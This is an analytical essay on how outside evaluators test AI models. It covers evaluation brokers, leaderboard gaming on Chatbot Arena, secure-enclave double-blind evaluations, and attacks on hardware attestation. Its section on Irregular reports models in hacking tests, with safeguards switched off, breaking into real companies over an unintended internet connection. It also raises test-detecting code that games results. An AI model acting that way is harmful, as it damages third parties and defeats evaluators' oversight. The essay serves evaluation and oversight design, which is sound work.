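In February 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, a government body within the Department of Commerce, announced a plan to design model tests with the company Scale AI, which would run them. A provider of any size could then test its model once and, if it wished, share the results with a network of AI safety institutes around the world. Scale was the first outside evaluator the institute had authorised to assess models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*.

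If ten governments each tested the models of six providers, they would need 60 rounds of testing. Under the Scale plan, they could manage with six. Scale also argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing facilities at great cost, and still couldn't keep up with demand.

The plan had two weaknesses as a source of evidence for regulators. First, sharing results was optional, so a provider could take the test and withhold a bad score. Second, Scale's main business was supplying training data to the AI industry, which it was going to test. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. A rival of Meta would then have had good reason to hesitate before giving Scale an unreleased model.

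There appears to be no public record of a provider's results reaching the institutes this way. The network that was to receive them has since been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and has refocused on the science of evaluation (*NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, 2026). Its members are nine countries and the European Union. The American member is now a centre called CAISI, whose role NIST (2026) describes as promoting good methods, including its own draft guidance on automated tests. The network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026. UK AISI, the British member, expects agreement on methods to make evaluations easier to compare. It probably will, but a regulator who wants a score still has to get it from a provider or an evaluator.

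### The case for a broker

A broker could set common terms that a lone evaluator is too weak to demand. When OpenAI offered SecureBio five days, SecureBio could accept or get no access. If every major evaluator worked through a broker that insisted on 20 business days, a provider would have to grant the 20 days or have no outside evaluation to show. This works only if the provider needs the evaluation, which is why Kokotajlo wants a legal duty behind it.

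Common terms would also make results easier to compare. An evaluator that runs the same questions on ten models, with the same time and level of access for each, can rank them more reliably than a reader can from ten reports produced under ten different contracts. Providers and evaluators would have fewer contracts to negotiate.

The shortage of experts is another reason to use a shared organisation. Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom told NPR that the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations. In the same report, Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the consultancy Adelard, said that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. A single model may raise issues of privacy, mental health, cybersecurity and physical safety, and few regulators or small providers could hire specialists in all four. A shared organisation could employ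 a team of them and keep it busy.

A broker could also change who pays evaluators. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that leading AI companies pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They estimate that a top company would pay $10 million to $50 million, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. The fund, run by an independent non-profit, would choose and pay the evaluators and move them to a different company after a set period. A company that disliked a report could no longer punish the evaluator by taking its money elsewhere.

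Koivula and Tlaie base their model on Germany's TÜV inspection system. It grew out of an association that more than 20 entrepreneurs set up to inspect and insure boilers after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865. The companies that needed inspection founded the association, so industry funding does not necessarily compromise a shared inspector. But a leaking boiler threatened its owner's workers and property first, which gave the owner a direct interest in strict inspection. An AI provider may lose more from a damaging report than from a harm that falls mostly on other people.

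Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares today's arrangements with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. Jefferson Public Radio reports that she, like Anthropic, favours pooled payment.

Pooled funding would not remove the pressure on evaluators to stay on good terms with companies so that they keep their access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, says evaluators have told her they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in. Under a voluntary scheme, a provider can still refuse access to an evaluator that a fund has chosen. A legal duty would prevent that, but Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that it might encourage companies to do only the minimum.

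### Irregular's open connection

The startup Irregular tests how well AI models can hack. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google were all using it, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. This made Irregular a shared tester, though no authority had appointed it as a broker.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a made-up company's systems and retrieve hidden information. Providers switch off the model's safeguards for such tests to measure what it can do, Semafor reports. That leaves the isolation of the test environment as the main protection for everyone outside it. A misconfiguration left Irregular's test machines connected to the internet. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the prompts told Anthropic's models that they were in a simulation without internet access,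 but set no limits on where they could look.

A poorly chosen name made things worse. One test was meant to show whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from an invented medium-sized company. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the startup's engineers gave the company a name that matched a real domain, although they typically check for this. A model that looked up its target on the open internet found a real organisation and attacked it.

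The internet connection was the more serious mistake, because without it the name would have done no harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports break-ins at three organisations. Judging by the descriptions in The Record, only one seems to have depended on the name. Another involved the Python Package Index, a public library of software. In the third, a model scanned thousands of targets before it exploited a database flaw at a real company.

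All four providers had incidents.

| Provider | What happened | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three incidents in six test runs, the earliest in April | Anthropic published them on 30 July after reviewing its records |
| OpenAI | A model exploited a real website that shared its domain with the made-up target | OpenAI described it in a post in early August |
| Meta | A model broke into one company | Meta disclosed it |
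| Google | Gemini got into three companies in May, once by guessing a password and twice with login details it found online | Google confirmed it to the Wall Street Journal |

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection during the tests. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, about three months after the earliest of the three incidents. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it reviewed 141,006 test runs. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in which a misconfigured test had also let a model onto the internet. By then the company had scanned about 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

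*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with its testing partner. OpenAI called it a misconfiguration of the testing environment, in a post quoted in Willison's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026). Each explanation is consistent with a gap in checking, where each of two organisations assumes the other has checked, and a shared tester has such a gap with every client.

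Irregular replied that this was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", and that no issues remained open. Semafor reports that it has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests. TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* reports that when Google's incidents came to light, Irregular said they arose from the same issue that had affected the other labs. Complex's *Google's Gemini AI Reportedly Hacked Three Companies During Security Tests* reports that Irregular also said it had notified all the relevant labs in late July and had fixed every known problem on its side.

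The reply is right that the models didn't have to defeat any barrier to get online, but it is less convincing as an account of everything that went wrong. Irregular's post-mortem covers only the case of the matching name, and a critic quoted in The Record objected that a shared cause does not make several break-ins a single incident. Anthropic has since signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks, with wide access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff. That should clarify what the models did, but explaining how the machines got online may also require Irregular's records.

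Google hadn't thought its incidents worth disclosing, because the intrusions caused no harm and Gemini stopped once it identified the systems as real. A regulator might have judged differently. When four providers have the same fault at the same contractor, that points to a problem with the contractor, but a regulator who hears from only one of them cannot see it.

This was a common-mode failure, meaning one fault that defeats several supposedly separate checks at once. Four large companies were each having their models tested, which a regulator could have counted as four independent precautions. But sharing a tester also made the repair easier, because when Irregular cut off internet access, it fixed the problem for all its clients. If each provider had used its own tester, each would have had to look for such mistakes separately.

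### Chatbot Arena and the 27 variants

A broker can also distort results by following its own rules. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model, similar to a chess rating. By early 2025 providers were quoting these ratings when they launched new models.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues studied about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. To identify models listed on the site under cover names, they collected contests and asked each model who had made it. They found that a handful of providers were testing several versions privately and publishing only the one they chose. Meta tested 27 versions before launching Llama 4 in April 2025.

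Testing many versions of a model raises the highest score even if none is better than the others. If 27 versions are equally good and chance varies their measured scores with a standard deviation of around 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues checked the role of chance by entering two identical copies of one model, which scored 17 points apart.

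The researchers also found that some providers received far more of the site's data than others. They estimated that OpenAI and Google had received 20.4% and 19.2% of all the data, while 83 models with openly available weights had received 29.7% between them. Providers can train on this data, and in one experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. The experiment used a related benchmark in which an AI model picks the winner, so the gain may not carry over fully to human voters. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. This gave them a stake in the outcome but also let them run the test with identical copies.

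The site's operators disputed the conclusions. They said that any provider could submit models for testing, and that nobody is treated unfairly if a competitor chooses to submit more. They called the study's simulation flawed because it treated the versions as equally good, when a provider may be finding the one people like best. They also said that they published a score only for the model a provider released, so no provider could report its highest score from private testing.

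Part of this is persuasive, because new votes keep arriving after a launch and will gradually shrink a lead that came from luck but not one that reflects voters' preferences. But the safeguard about released models had already failed with Llama 4. The version that reached second place was an experimental one tuned for conversation, and the version Meta released for download ranked far lower. The operators acknowledged that Meta had not followed their policy as they intended, and they changed the policy.

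Singh and colleagues recommended a ban on withdrawing scores and a public limit on the number of private versions. Similar rules would have helped the Scale plan, which also let providers see a result before deciding whether to share it. In the running example, the regulator needs to know how many versions the provider tested as well as how the best one did. A broker sees every attempt, so it could publish the number of versions, but it may be reluctant to if it relies on providers to keep supplying new models, as Chatbot Arena does.

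### One evaluator or ten

Irregular's mistake spread because its clients shared an evaluator, but separate evaluators are not always safer. In a hypothetical case with ten providers, each evaluator has a 2% chance of failing in a given year, and its failure leaves every provider that depends on it unchecked.

With one shared evaluator, there is a 2% chance that all ten providers go unchecked and a 98% chance that none does. With ten independent evaluators, the chance that all ten providers go unchecked is 0.02^10, which is negligible, but the chance that at least one goes unchecked rises to 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%.

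The expected number of unchecked providers is 0.2 under both designs (0.02 × 10 for the shared evaluator and 10 × 0.02 for the ten separate ones). Failures are less frequent with the shared evaluator, but each one leaves all ten providers unchecked instead of just one. A compromise with two evaluators, each responsible for five providers, also gives 0.2.

| Design | At least one unchecked | Three or more unchecked | All ten unchecked |
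|---|---|---|---|
| One shared evaluator | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Two evaluators with five providers each | 4% | 4% | 0.04% |
| Ten independent evaluators | 18% | 0.09% | Almost zero |

If a single unchecked provider could cause a catastrophe, for example by releasing a model that helps people make biological weapons, one shared evaluator is much better than ten separate ones. Ten separate evaluators are far safer if society can cope with one bad model but not with many, perhaps because hospitals can switch to another provider while the first one fixes its product. They are slightly safer even if two unchecked providers are enough to cause serious harm, because the chance that two or more go unchecked is 1.6% with ten evaluators and 2% with a shared one.

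The calculation assumes equal failure rates, but real rates could differ. A shared evaluator with pooled experts might fail only 1% of the time, which would halve the expected number of unchecked providers. A broker captured by several large clients might fail more often than a small independent one. The calculation also treats every failure as a missed check, but Irregular's tests harmed outside companies. When a test can do damage, a shared fault becomes more dangerous with every client that runs it.

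Ten evaluators that look separate to a regulator may not be independent. They may use the same testing software, hire from the same small pool of people or send their hacking tests to the same contractor. Suppose that each evaluator fails about 2% of the time, and that half of this risk comes from a fault they all share. Compared with fully independent failures, the chance that at least one provider goes unchecked falls from 18% to about 10%, but the chance that all ten go unchecked rises from almost zero to 1%, which is half the risk under a single broker.

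To estimate the real risk, a regulator would need to know which tools and contractors the evaluators share. California's IVOs will have to report their methods and any changes in their funding each year, but SB 813 does not specifically require them to name their contractors.

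## Running an evaluation inside a secure enclave

A broker that holds both the weights and the test questions can leak them, and Irregular's open connection showed how far the effects of one contractor's mistake can spread. For a single evaluation, a computer can handle these secrets instead of the broker. The provider sends it the model, the evaluator sends it the questions, and it runs the test, releases the result and erases everything else. This is an improvement only if the computer's owner can't look inside it or change the program.

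Trask and colleagues illustrate the idea with a classic problem in cryptography. Two millionaires want to know which of them is richer, but neither will reveal a bank balance. One of them starts a computer running a short public program that takes two numbers, reports which is larger, deletes both and shuts down. Both confirm that it is running exactly this program, and then enter their balances. In an AI evaluation, the weights and the questions take the place of the balances.

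A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated area of a computer whose memory the operator cannot read. Intel and AMD sell processors with this feature, and Nvidia has extended it to GPUs, the chips that run most large AI models. Early enclaves protected a single program and had little memory, which made them difficult to use for AI. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) explains that newer enclaves can hold a complete virtual machine with its own operating system.

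### How the enclave keeps its operator out

When an enclave starts, the processor generates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The key stays in dedicated hardware that no software can read, and the processor destroys it when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave also encrypts whatever it writes to disk, using keys that exist only in the protected memory. A cloud company employee who copied the memory or took the disk would get only encrypted data.

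Most of a large model's computation runs on GPUs, so the protection has to extend to them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how this works on a recent generation of Nvidia chips. The hardware encrypts the link between the processor and the GPU, and the links between GPUs when several share a model. Each GPU releases the keys for these links only after its own attestation succeeds.

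None of this guards against the software inside the enclave, which has access to the unencrypted weights and questions. Encrypted memory does not stop that software from copying the questions to an outside address. The enclave therefore needs a stripped-down operating system with no keyboard, screen or remote login, and applications that cannot freely send messages out. The provider and the evaluator also need proof that the machine is running this software and not an ordinary version that allows remote login.

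### Checking the machine before sending anything

The proof is an attestation, a signed list of hashes that a machine makes as its software loads. The firmware hashes, or measures, the core of the operating system before starting it, and each layer does the same for the next, up to the program that runs the test. Altering the core of the operating system changes its hash, and the altered system cannot prevent this because the firmware takes the hash before the system starts.

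The cloud company cannot forge the signed report, because the signing key comes from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip. It also cannot reuse an old report, because the evaluator accepts only a report that includes its new random number, called a nonce. If the company saved a genuine report on Monday and loaded spying software on Tuesday, the saved report could not contain Tuesday's nonce.

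The cloud company might also forward the random number to an honest enclave, pass its fresh report back to the evaluator, and collect the questions on a different machine. To prevent this, the enclave creates a new key pair when it starts and puts the public key in the signed report. The evaluator uses that key to set up an encrypted connection, so only the enclave that produced the report can read what the evaluator sends.

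The evaluator must also know which software each hash represents, and reproducible builds make this possible. The developers publish the source code and set up the build process so that anyone who repeats it gets a bit-for-bit identical file, and therefore the same hash. An evaluator without the skills to repeat the build can ask someone it trusts to do it. Trask and colleagues point out that one honest person who rebuilds the software and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

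Each party checks the signature, the random number and every hash itself, so neither has to rely on the other's verdict on the machine. Each sends its secret only if everything matches. If the evaluator in the running example finds one unexpected hash, it doesn't send its questions and loses only time.

Nobody outside Intel or AMD can rebuild the lowest layers, which include the processor's internal code, because the source is secret. Trask and colleagues consider this unavoidable, since the parties already rely on the manufacturer to sign the report. They add that every customer gets the same internal code, so a cloud company cannot use it to target one evaluator. The report also shows which version is running, so the evaluator can refuse an old one. This matters because researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves.

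### Code that neither side wants to show

The two millionaires could read their whole program, but a provider and an evaluator may not want to show each other their code. The provider's inference code, which turns a prompt into a response, can reveal how its model is built, and the evaluator's scoring code can reveal what the evaluator is looking for. Bucknall and colleagues list both model architecture and evaluation methods among the things the parties may want to keep private. But if the evaluator can't read the inference code, it can't see whether that code saves a copy of the questions for the provider.

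Trask and colleagues get around this by breaking the code into small pieces. AI programs consist largely of calls to open-source libraries such as PyTorch, and a single call may do no more than add two arrays of numbers. The order and combination of the calls may be valuable, but the individual operations don't need to be secret. The provider shows most of its code and hides the sensitive parts. A program called syft-restrict then checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. If a hidden line opens a network connection, for example, the check fails and the evaluator can refuse to let the code run. The evaluator can hide parts of its own code from the provider in the same way.

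The approved list controls only where data can go, so hidden code made entirely of permitted arithmetic could still recognise a test and produce more cautious answers, much as Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests and reduced the cars' emissions.

Results can also leak the weights, because they are supposed to leave the enclave. Code hidden in the evaluator's scoring program could write pieces of the weights into a long results file without opening a network connection. The provider can limit the damage by allowing only a short result. A score between 0.0 and 100.0 has 1,001 possible values, which is about 10 bits of information, while a model that fills an 80-gigabyte GPU contains 640 billion bits. The evaluator's questions are easier to protect from this kind of leak. If the results go only to the evaluator, the provider's hidden code can't use them to send the questions back to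 the provider.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini

The non-profit OpenMined has spent nearly a decade developing PySyft, the software that manages these approvals. One of its earlier projects protected only one side's secrets. In 2023 the French video platform Dailymotion put data about its recommendations on a secure server and gave outside researchers fake data to use while developing their code. Dailymotion then reviewed the code and ran it on the real data. Beers and Toner report that the researchers found no disproportionate promotion of highly suggestive videos and never saw the real data.

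The 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, which OpenMined supported, used GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and five of the public biology questions. Once the model and questions were in the enclave, the run took less than two hours. Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code, so the method did not yet hide the code along with the data. The trial showed that a company and a government body could share control of a test, but because it used an obsolete model and only five public questions, it gave little evidence about whether either would risk a real secret.

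Google DeepMind took that risk in the pilot that Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced on 27 August 2026. *Double Blind Evals*, the technical paper, sets out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The provider prepares its weights and inference code, the evaluator prepares its questions and evaluation code, and they agree to go ahead.
2. One of them starts a GPU enclave at a cloud company and pays for it. This gives it one special power, which is to switch the enclave off.
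3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, each can upload a fake version of its model or questions for the other to practise on. They can skip this step if a standard interface will do.
5. Each party uploads its real model or questions, along with its code, in which it may have blacked out some parts.
6. Each party reviews the other's code, with confirmation that the hidden parts use only approved operations, and tells the enclave whether it approves.
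7. When both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever party or parties they chose.

A provider that hosts the enclave can switch it off, but it cannot watch the answers come in and stop the test when they start to look bad. It can still stop the test before it has produced anything, and a regulator would want to know how many runs the host had abandoned.

For the pilot, Google streamed the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite into an enclave in its own cloud, with an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100 GPU. The MLCommons questions covered dangers including cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm, violent crime, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Singapore's AI safety institute separately tested the same model with private prompts designed to draw out content harmful in Singapore's context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation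 of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

AVERI's staff read the responses because they had to judge them. In the general design in *Double Blind Evals*, only aggregate scores leave the enclave, so the pilot revealed more about the model than the design requires. The staff still learned no more than an ordinary customer would by asking the same questions.

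The paper doesn't report scores from either test, the number of prompts or the length of the runs. Google's announcement refers readers to it for "methodology and findings", but the findings are about whether the method works. A regulator can learn from the paper that two evaluators tested a proprietary Google model without handing over their questions in plain text, but nothing about how safe the model is.

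### What AVERI still had to take on trust

The pilot fell short of its own design in three places, all of which Trask and colleagues acknowledge. The most serious is that the hidden code was not checked against the approved list. That check would have required Google to run Gemini using only open-source operations, which the team judged too large an engineering job for the project. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code that handled its questions, and syft-restrict could not verify the rest. AVERI knew this and accepted it. The model server communicated through a type of connection that links programs on the same machine, which is somewhat reassuring, but AVERI couldn't confirm that the uninspected code had no other way to send data out.

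Google publishes the source code for the enclave's operating system and the hashes to expect, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build needs private signing keys as an input, so nobody without the keys can reproduce it. AVERI could compare the enclave's hash with the one on Google's list, but it could not independently establish that this hash came from building the published source code.

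Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, but in the full design each party checks the report for itself against the chip manufacturer's certificate.

These gaps matter more because Google was both the cloud company and the model provider in the pilot. If a rival such as Anthropic had tested its model in Google's cloud, it would have needed Google's help to exploit most of these gaps and steal the test questions, and Google would have had little to gain by helping.

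Isaac and colleagues state without qualification that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts, which is fair if everyone behaves as intended. The pilot made it very unlikely that the questions would end up in the next model's training data through a forgotten log. It gave less protection against deliberate theft, because a determined provider could have used the code that AVERI was unable to read to steal them. The arrangement should be enough for an evaluator that is mainly worried about carelessness, but an evaluator worried about deception should probably wait until the missing pieces are in place.

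Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could make it safer to test how well models can hack. They write that if a model tried to alter its test environment, the enclave's hash would stop matching and the machine would halt immediately. But the measurements they describe take place while the software is loading, so detecting such a change would require measurements to continue after the test began. More simply, if the network settings were part of the measured software, Irregular's clients could have checked before each test that the machines had no route to the internet.

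### The audit protocol from Cambridge

In the pilot, only the participants could confirm that the test ran properly. Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge designed a protocol whose results outsiders can also check. The auditor and the regulator first agree on the audit code and the questions. The regulator in the running example would then know the hash of the audit it had approved and could reject a result from any other audit.

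The audit begins when the enclave starts, creates a key pair and publishes a signed report containing the public key. The provider checks the report and encrypts its model so that only this enclave can decrypt it. The auditor does the same with its code and questions. The enclave then runs the audit code against the model in a sandbox, a walled-off area that stops malicious code from either side interfering with the rest of the enclave. The audit code then produces one overall result. The enclave hashes the model and the audit, and signs a statement that ties both hashes to the result. It publishes the statement in a transparency log (a public record in which later changes are detectable) and shuts down.

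This approach needs less code review than PySyft's. The provider never reads the audit code and relies on the sandbox and the single overall score to protect its weights. A dishonest auditor could still hide a few bits of the model in the score, but at 10 bits per score it could extract very little of the model.

The published version is a design for researchers and needs more work before anyone relies on it. Schnabl and colleagues leave out some details that a real system needs, including protection against replay attacks. They write that the signed statement covers the result, but their pseudocode lists only the hashes of the model and the audit as signed data. If a programmer followed the pseudocode literally, anyone could publish a false score next to a genuine signature. The protocol also isn't designed to prevent denial-of-service attacks, in which someone blocks the test from running.

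The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, for which Amazon supplies both the cloud and the security hardware. Trask and colleagues assume that the cloud supplier and the hardware supplier will not collude, which gives no protection when both are Amazon.

### What the 2025 prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small model whose weights Meta has published. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. Nitro Enclaves could not use a GPU, so they ran the model on CPUs and compressed it to 4 bits per weight to fit it into memory. They compared the enclave run with runs of the same compressed model on unprotected CPUs and an uncompressed version on a GPU.

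| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic responses | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and about 8 minutes on the GPU. The paper reports that the enclave costs 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but this figure matches the price of the unprotected four-core machine ($2.61 ÷ $0.12). By the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

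The enclave caused very little of that slowdown. With the same number of cores, it reduced the speed by 10%, from 2.04 to 1.84 tokens per second. It roughly doubled the price, because the researchers had to rent a larger machine to have four cores left for the enclave. Almost all the remaining difference came from running an AI model without a GPU.

The compressed model scored 51.4% on general knowledge in the enclave, while the full version, which could also take in longer prompts, scored 58.9% on the GPU. The three processor-based runs differed by up to four points because of randomness in the model's answers, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the gap is probably real. Compression could therefore make a test of dangerous knowledge misleading. A compressed model might fail questions about biological weapons that the full model would answer correctly, and the regulator would receive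 a genuine, signed score that made the full model look safer than it is.

In a preparatory step of the protocol, an enclave compresses the model and signs a statement that the small version came from the large one. This proves where the small model came from, but the regulator still has to judge whether the two are similar enough. They were similar enough on toxic language, where the compressed model in the enclave gave 12 toxic responses out of 500 and the full model gave 13.

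### What it costs on a GPU

Schnabl and colleagues expected that a version on suitable GPUs might bring the overhead down to about five times. Trask and colleagues give a figure of less than 5%, but they took it from a 2023 Nvidia blog post rather than measuring it in the pilot. The best recent measurements come from Asad and Grunseid, who ran the same models on the same Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) GPUs with protection on and off. Their headline figure for well-configured systems is a loss of 1% to 3%.

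The table compares some of their measurements with the Cambridge result. Speeds are in tokens per second, and the GPU tests handled 64 requests at a time.

| Model and hardware | Unprotected | Protected | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, four processor cores (2025) | 2.04 | 1.84 | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B, one GPU, standard software | 11,137 | 6,805 | 39% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B, one GPU | 2,637 | 2,592 | 2% |
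| MiniMax-M2.7, eight GPUs, tuned software | 4,170 | 3,943 | 5% |

Protection slows a GPU mostly by slowing communication. Calculations run at almost full speed, but every instruction from the processor to the GPU has to cross an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid found that sending one instruction took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, about 12 more. In one test, a small model needed about 185 instructions for each step of its output. At 12 extra microseconds each, those instructions add about 2.2 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5, and the model's output rate fell by a third.

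The remedy is to record the whole sequence of instructions in advance and send it as a single package. In a simplified test program, this reduced the time for a protected step from 2.41 to 1.04 times that of an unprotected step.

Qwen3-8B lost 39% for a related reason. A GPU normally starts on the next token while the last one is still travelling back to the processor. With protection on, the GPU had to wait for each token to arrive, so it sat idle for part of every step. Nemotron's design already prevents this overlap, so protection slowed it only a little. Asad and Grunseid then tested a corrected version of the software on a third model, and the loss was below 1% in most conditions. An evaluator who rents a protected GPU may therefore find that standard software makes it run far slower than the headline figure suggests.

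When a model is spread over several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them slows it down, and better software cannot entirely remove the slowdown. For MiniMax-M2.7, which has 229 billion parameters, the typical loss of speed was 1.5% on four GPUs and 3.6% on eight, with 32 requests at a time and long answers. With answers of only 256 tokens, the loss rose to about 14%. Safety benchmarks often require short answers, such as a single letter on a multiple-choice test, so an evaluation's loss could easily be near the top of this range. At the GPU price in the Cambridge experiment, a 14% loss of speed would add only about two cents to the cost of 100,000 tokens.

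Loading a model also takes longer, because protection reduced the speed of transfers to the GPU from 51.6 to 3.5 gigabytes per second. An 80-gigabyte model would need about 23 seconds instead of less than 2. Each double-blind evaluation loads the model into a new enclave, but the extra 21 seconds are unlikely to stop anyone from running one.

Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, so an independent repeat of their measurements would be useful, although they note that Nvidia has reported similar results. They assumed that the protection works and measured only its computing overhead. They did not measure the time needed to start an enclave and attest to its software, which every new evaluation requires. Their figures still make it hard for a provider to refuse a double-blind test on the grounds that it takes too much computing power. According to Google Cloud, Apple's Private Cloud Compute,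 which handles AI requests from Apple devices, will use the same Intel and Nvidia protections.

Model size is a more serious limit. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues wrote that protected GPUs could not yet work together on one model. Asad and Grunseid ran models across eight protected GPUs, each with 183 gigabytes of usable memory. The total, about 1.46 terabytes, is enough to hold a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter. Trask and colleagues expect the leading models to outgrow a single machine, and they name protected clusters as their next milestone. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between machines, but they expect it to be harder to protect efficiently.

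### The work that is left for people

In both trials that OpenMined supported, the slowest part was the human work of drafting legal agreements and reviewing code. Trask and colleagues hope that this will eventually become as simple as looking for the padlock icon in a web browser. For now, if each of 6 providers wanted to work with each of 8 evaluators, they would still need to negotiate 48 agreements and review 48 sets of code.

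A central body could reduce that work without seeing any secrets. It could maintain a standard package of enclave software, publish its expected hashes, keep the list of approved operations, and announce which versions of a chip are too old to trust. In login-federation terms, it would be an authority that sets the rules, and the enclaves would replace the proxy that handles the messages. MLCommons already does something similar in medicine. Its MedPerf platform gives hospitals a common way to assess medical AI, and Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, reports that it can now run in Google's protected cloud without exposing the patient data or the model's code.

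Such a body could also approve a package with a hidden flaw. Every evaluation that used the package would then have the same flaw, even though every signed report would match the published hashes. Reproducible builds would not reveal the flaw, since they show only that the software matches its source code. Someone would still have to read the source code to find it.

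## How hardware attestation has been broken

Even if the enclave software has no flaws, an evaluator that accepts a signed hash must trust the chip's manufacturer to have designed the chip well and kept its keys secret, and must trust the machine's owner not to tamper with the machine. Researchers have shown that an owner can tamper cheaply, in one case with a circuit board that costs less than 50 euros.

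### Who an enclave depends on

Intel has two enclave technologies. SGX protects a single program, and TDX protects a whole virtual machine, as does AMD's SEV-SNP. All three are designed to keep data secret even from a hostile hypervisor, the software a cloud company uses to run its customers' virtual machines.

Users no longer need to trust the rest of the cloud company's software, but they depend heavily on one firm, the chip manufacturer. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), users must trust that AMD put no back doors in its chips, that it keeps its root keys secure, that its security processor's firmware has no exploitable flaws, and that its servers hand out authentic certificates.

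Large AI models run on GPUs, so attestation for them means trusting a second firm, Nvidia, as well as the processor maker. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) explains that Nvidia's GPU protection depends on a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, and an attacker who takes over that virtual machine also defeats the protection on the GPU. Most of Nvidia's design is secret. The researchers had to piece it together from patents, published code and intercepted messages between components, and an evaluator has even less chance of checking it.

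If 6 providers and 8 evaluators all ran their tests on Intel processors with Nvidia GPUs, all 48 pairings would depend on the same two companies' root keys. Stealing a root key would compromise all of them, but an attacker can also do a lot of damage with a key from a single chip. Each chip has its own signing key, which the manufacturer certifies. An evaluator that accepts reports from any genuine Intel chip will accept a forgery signed with one chip's stolen key, even if that chip was never in the provider's data center.

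### Three published attacks

The table compares three attacks that researchers published in 2025 and 2026.

| | Battering RAM | TEE.fail | Root seed extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needed | Brief access to the motherboard and a device costing under €50 | Access to the memory, equipment costing under $1,000, and control of the operating system | Administrator control of the machine and the ability to change its firmware |
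| What failed | Secrecy and attestation | Secrecy and attestation on Intel, secrecy on AMD | Attestation, and so the secrecy of anything sent in reliance on it |
| Products affected | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4, an older type of memory | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5, the newer type; some services that rely on Nvidia's attestation | First-generation AMD SEV-SNP processors, known as Milan |
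| Vendor's answer | Physical attacks are out of scope | Physical attacks are out of scope | The attack depends on a flaw that AMD fixed in 2021 |

### Attacks on memory

A server keeps most of its working data on memory modules outside the processor. The processor encrypts an enclave's data before sending it there, but this encryption is weaker on servers than on the PCs for which Intel first made SGX. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel made this change to raise the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. The server version no longer detects whether someone has altered the data or replaced it with an older copy. The same data stored in the same place also produces the same encrypted text every time, so an observer can recognise repeated values.

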